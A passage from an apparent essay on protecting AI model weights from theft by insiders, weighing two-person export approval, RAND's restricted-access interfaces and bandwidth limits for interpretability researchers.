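| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% |

Requiring two people to approve each export cuts the risk of theft about tenfold if there are 20 possible approvers to choose from. If there are 500, a patient spy could almost certainly recruit two of them, but the system would also have to select those recruits as approvers.

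However, many of a laboratory's staff need to use its models in order to improve them. RAND argues that most of this work doesn't require unrestricted access to the weights file. A restricted interface can let hundreds of people run or adjust a model while very few can copy it, which eases much of the conflict between security and productivity.

That reply is persuasive for routine tests, but it has two weaknesses. First, an interface is software, and RAND itself gives flaws in machine-learning software a score of 4 at OC3. Second, some research needs the weights themselves. Thiergart and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, has to take place inside the most protected area.

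It therefore seems sensible to limit the number of people who can copy the weights to the low tens, while letting more people use them. This limit would hinder interpretability researchers most. A laboratory could let them read the weights on machines behind a 1-megabit-per-second connection. They could then study every number in the file, but sending it out would take about six months.
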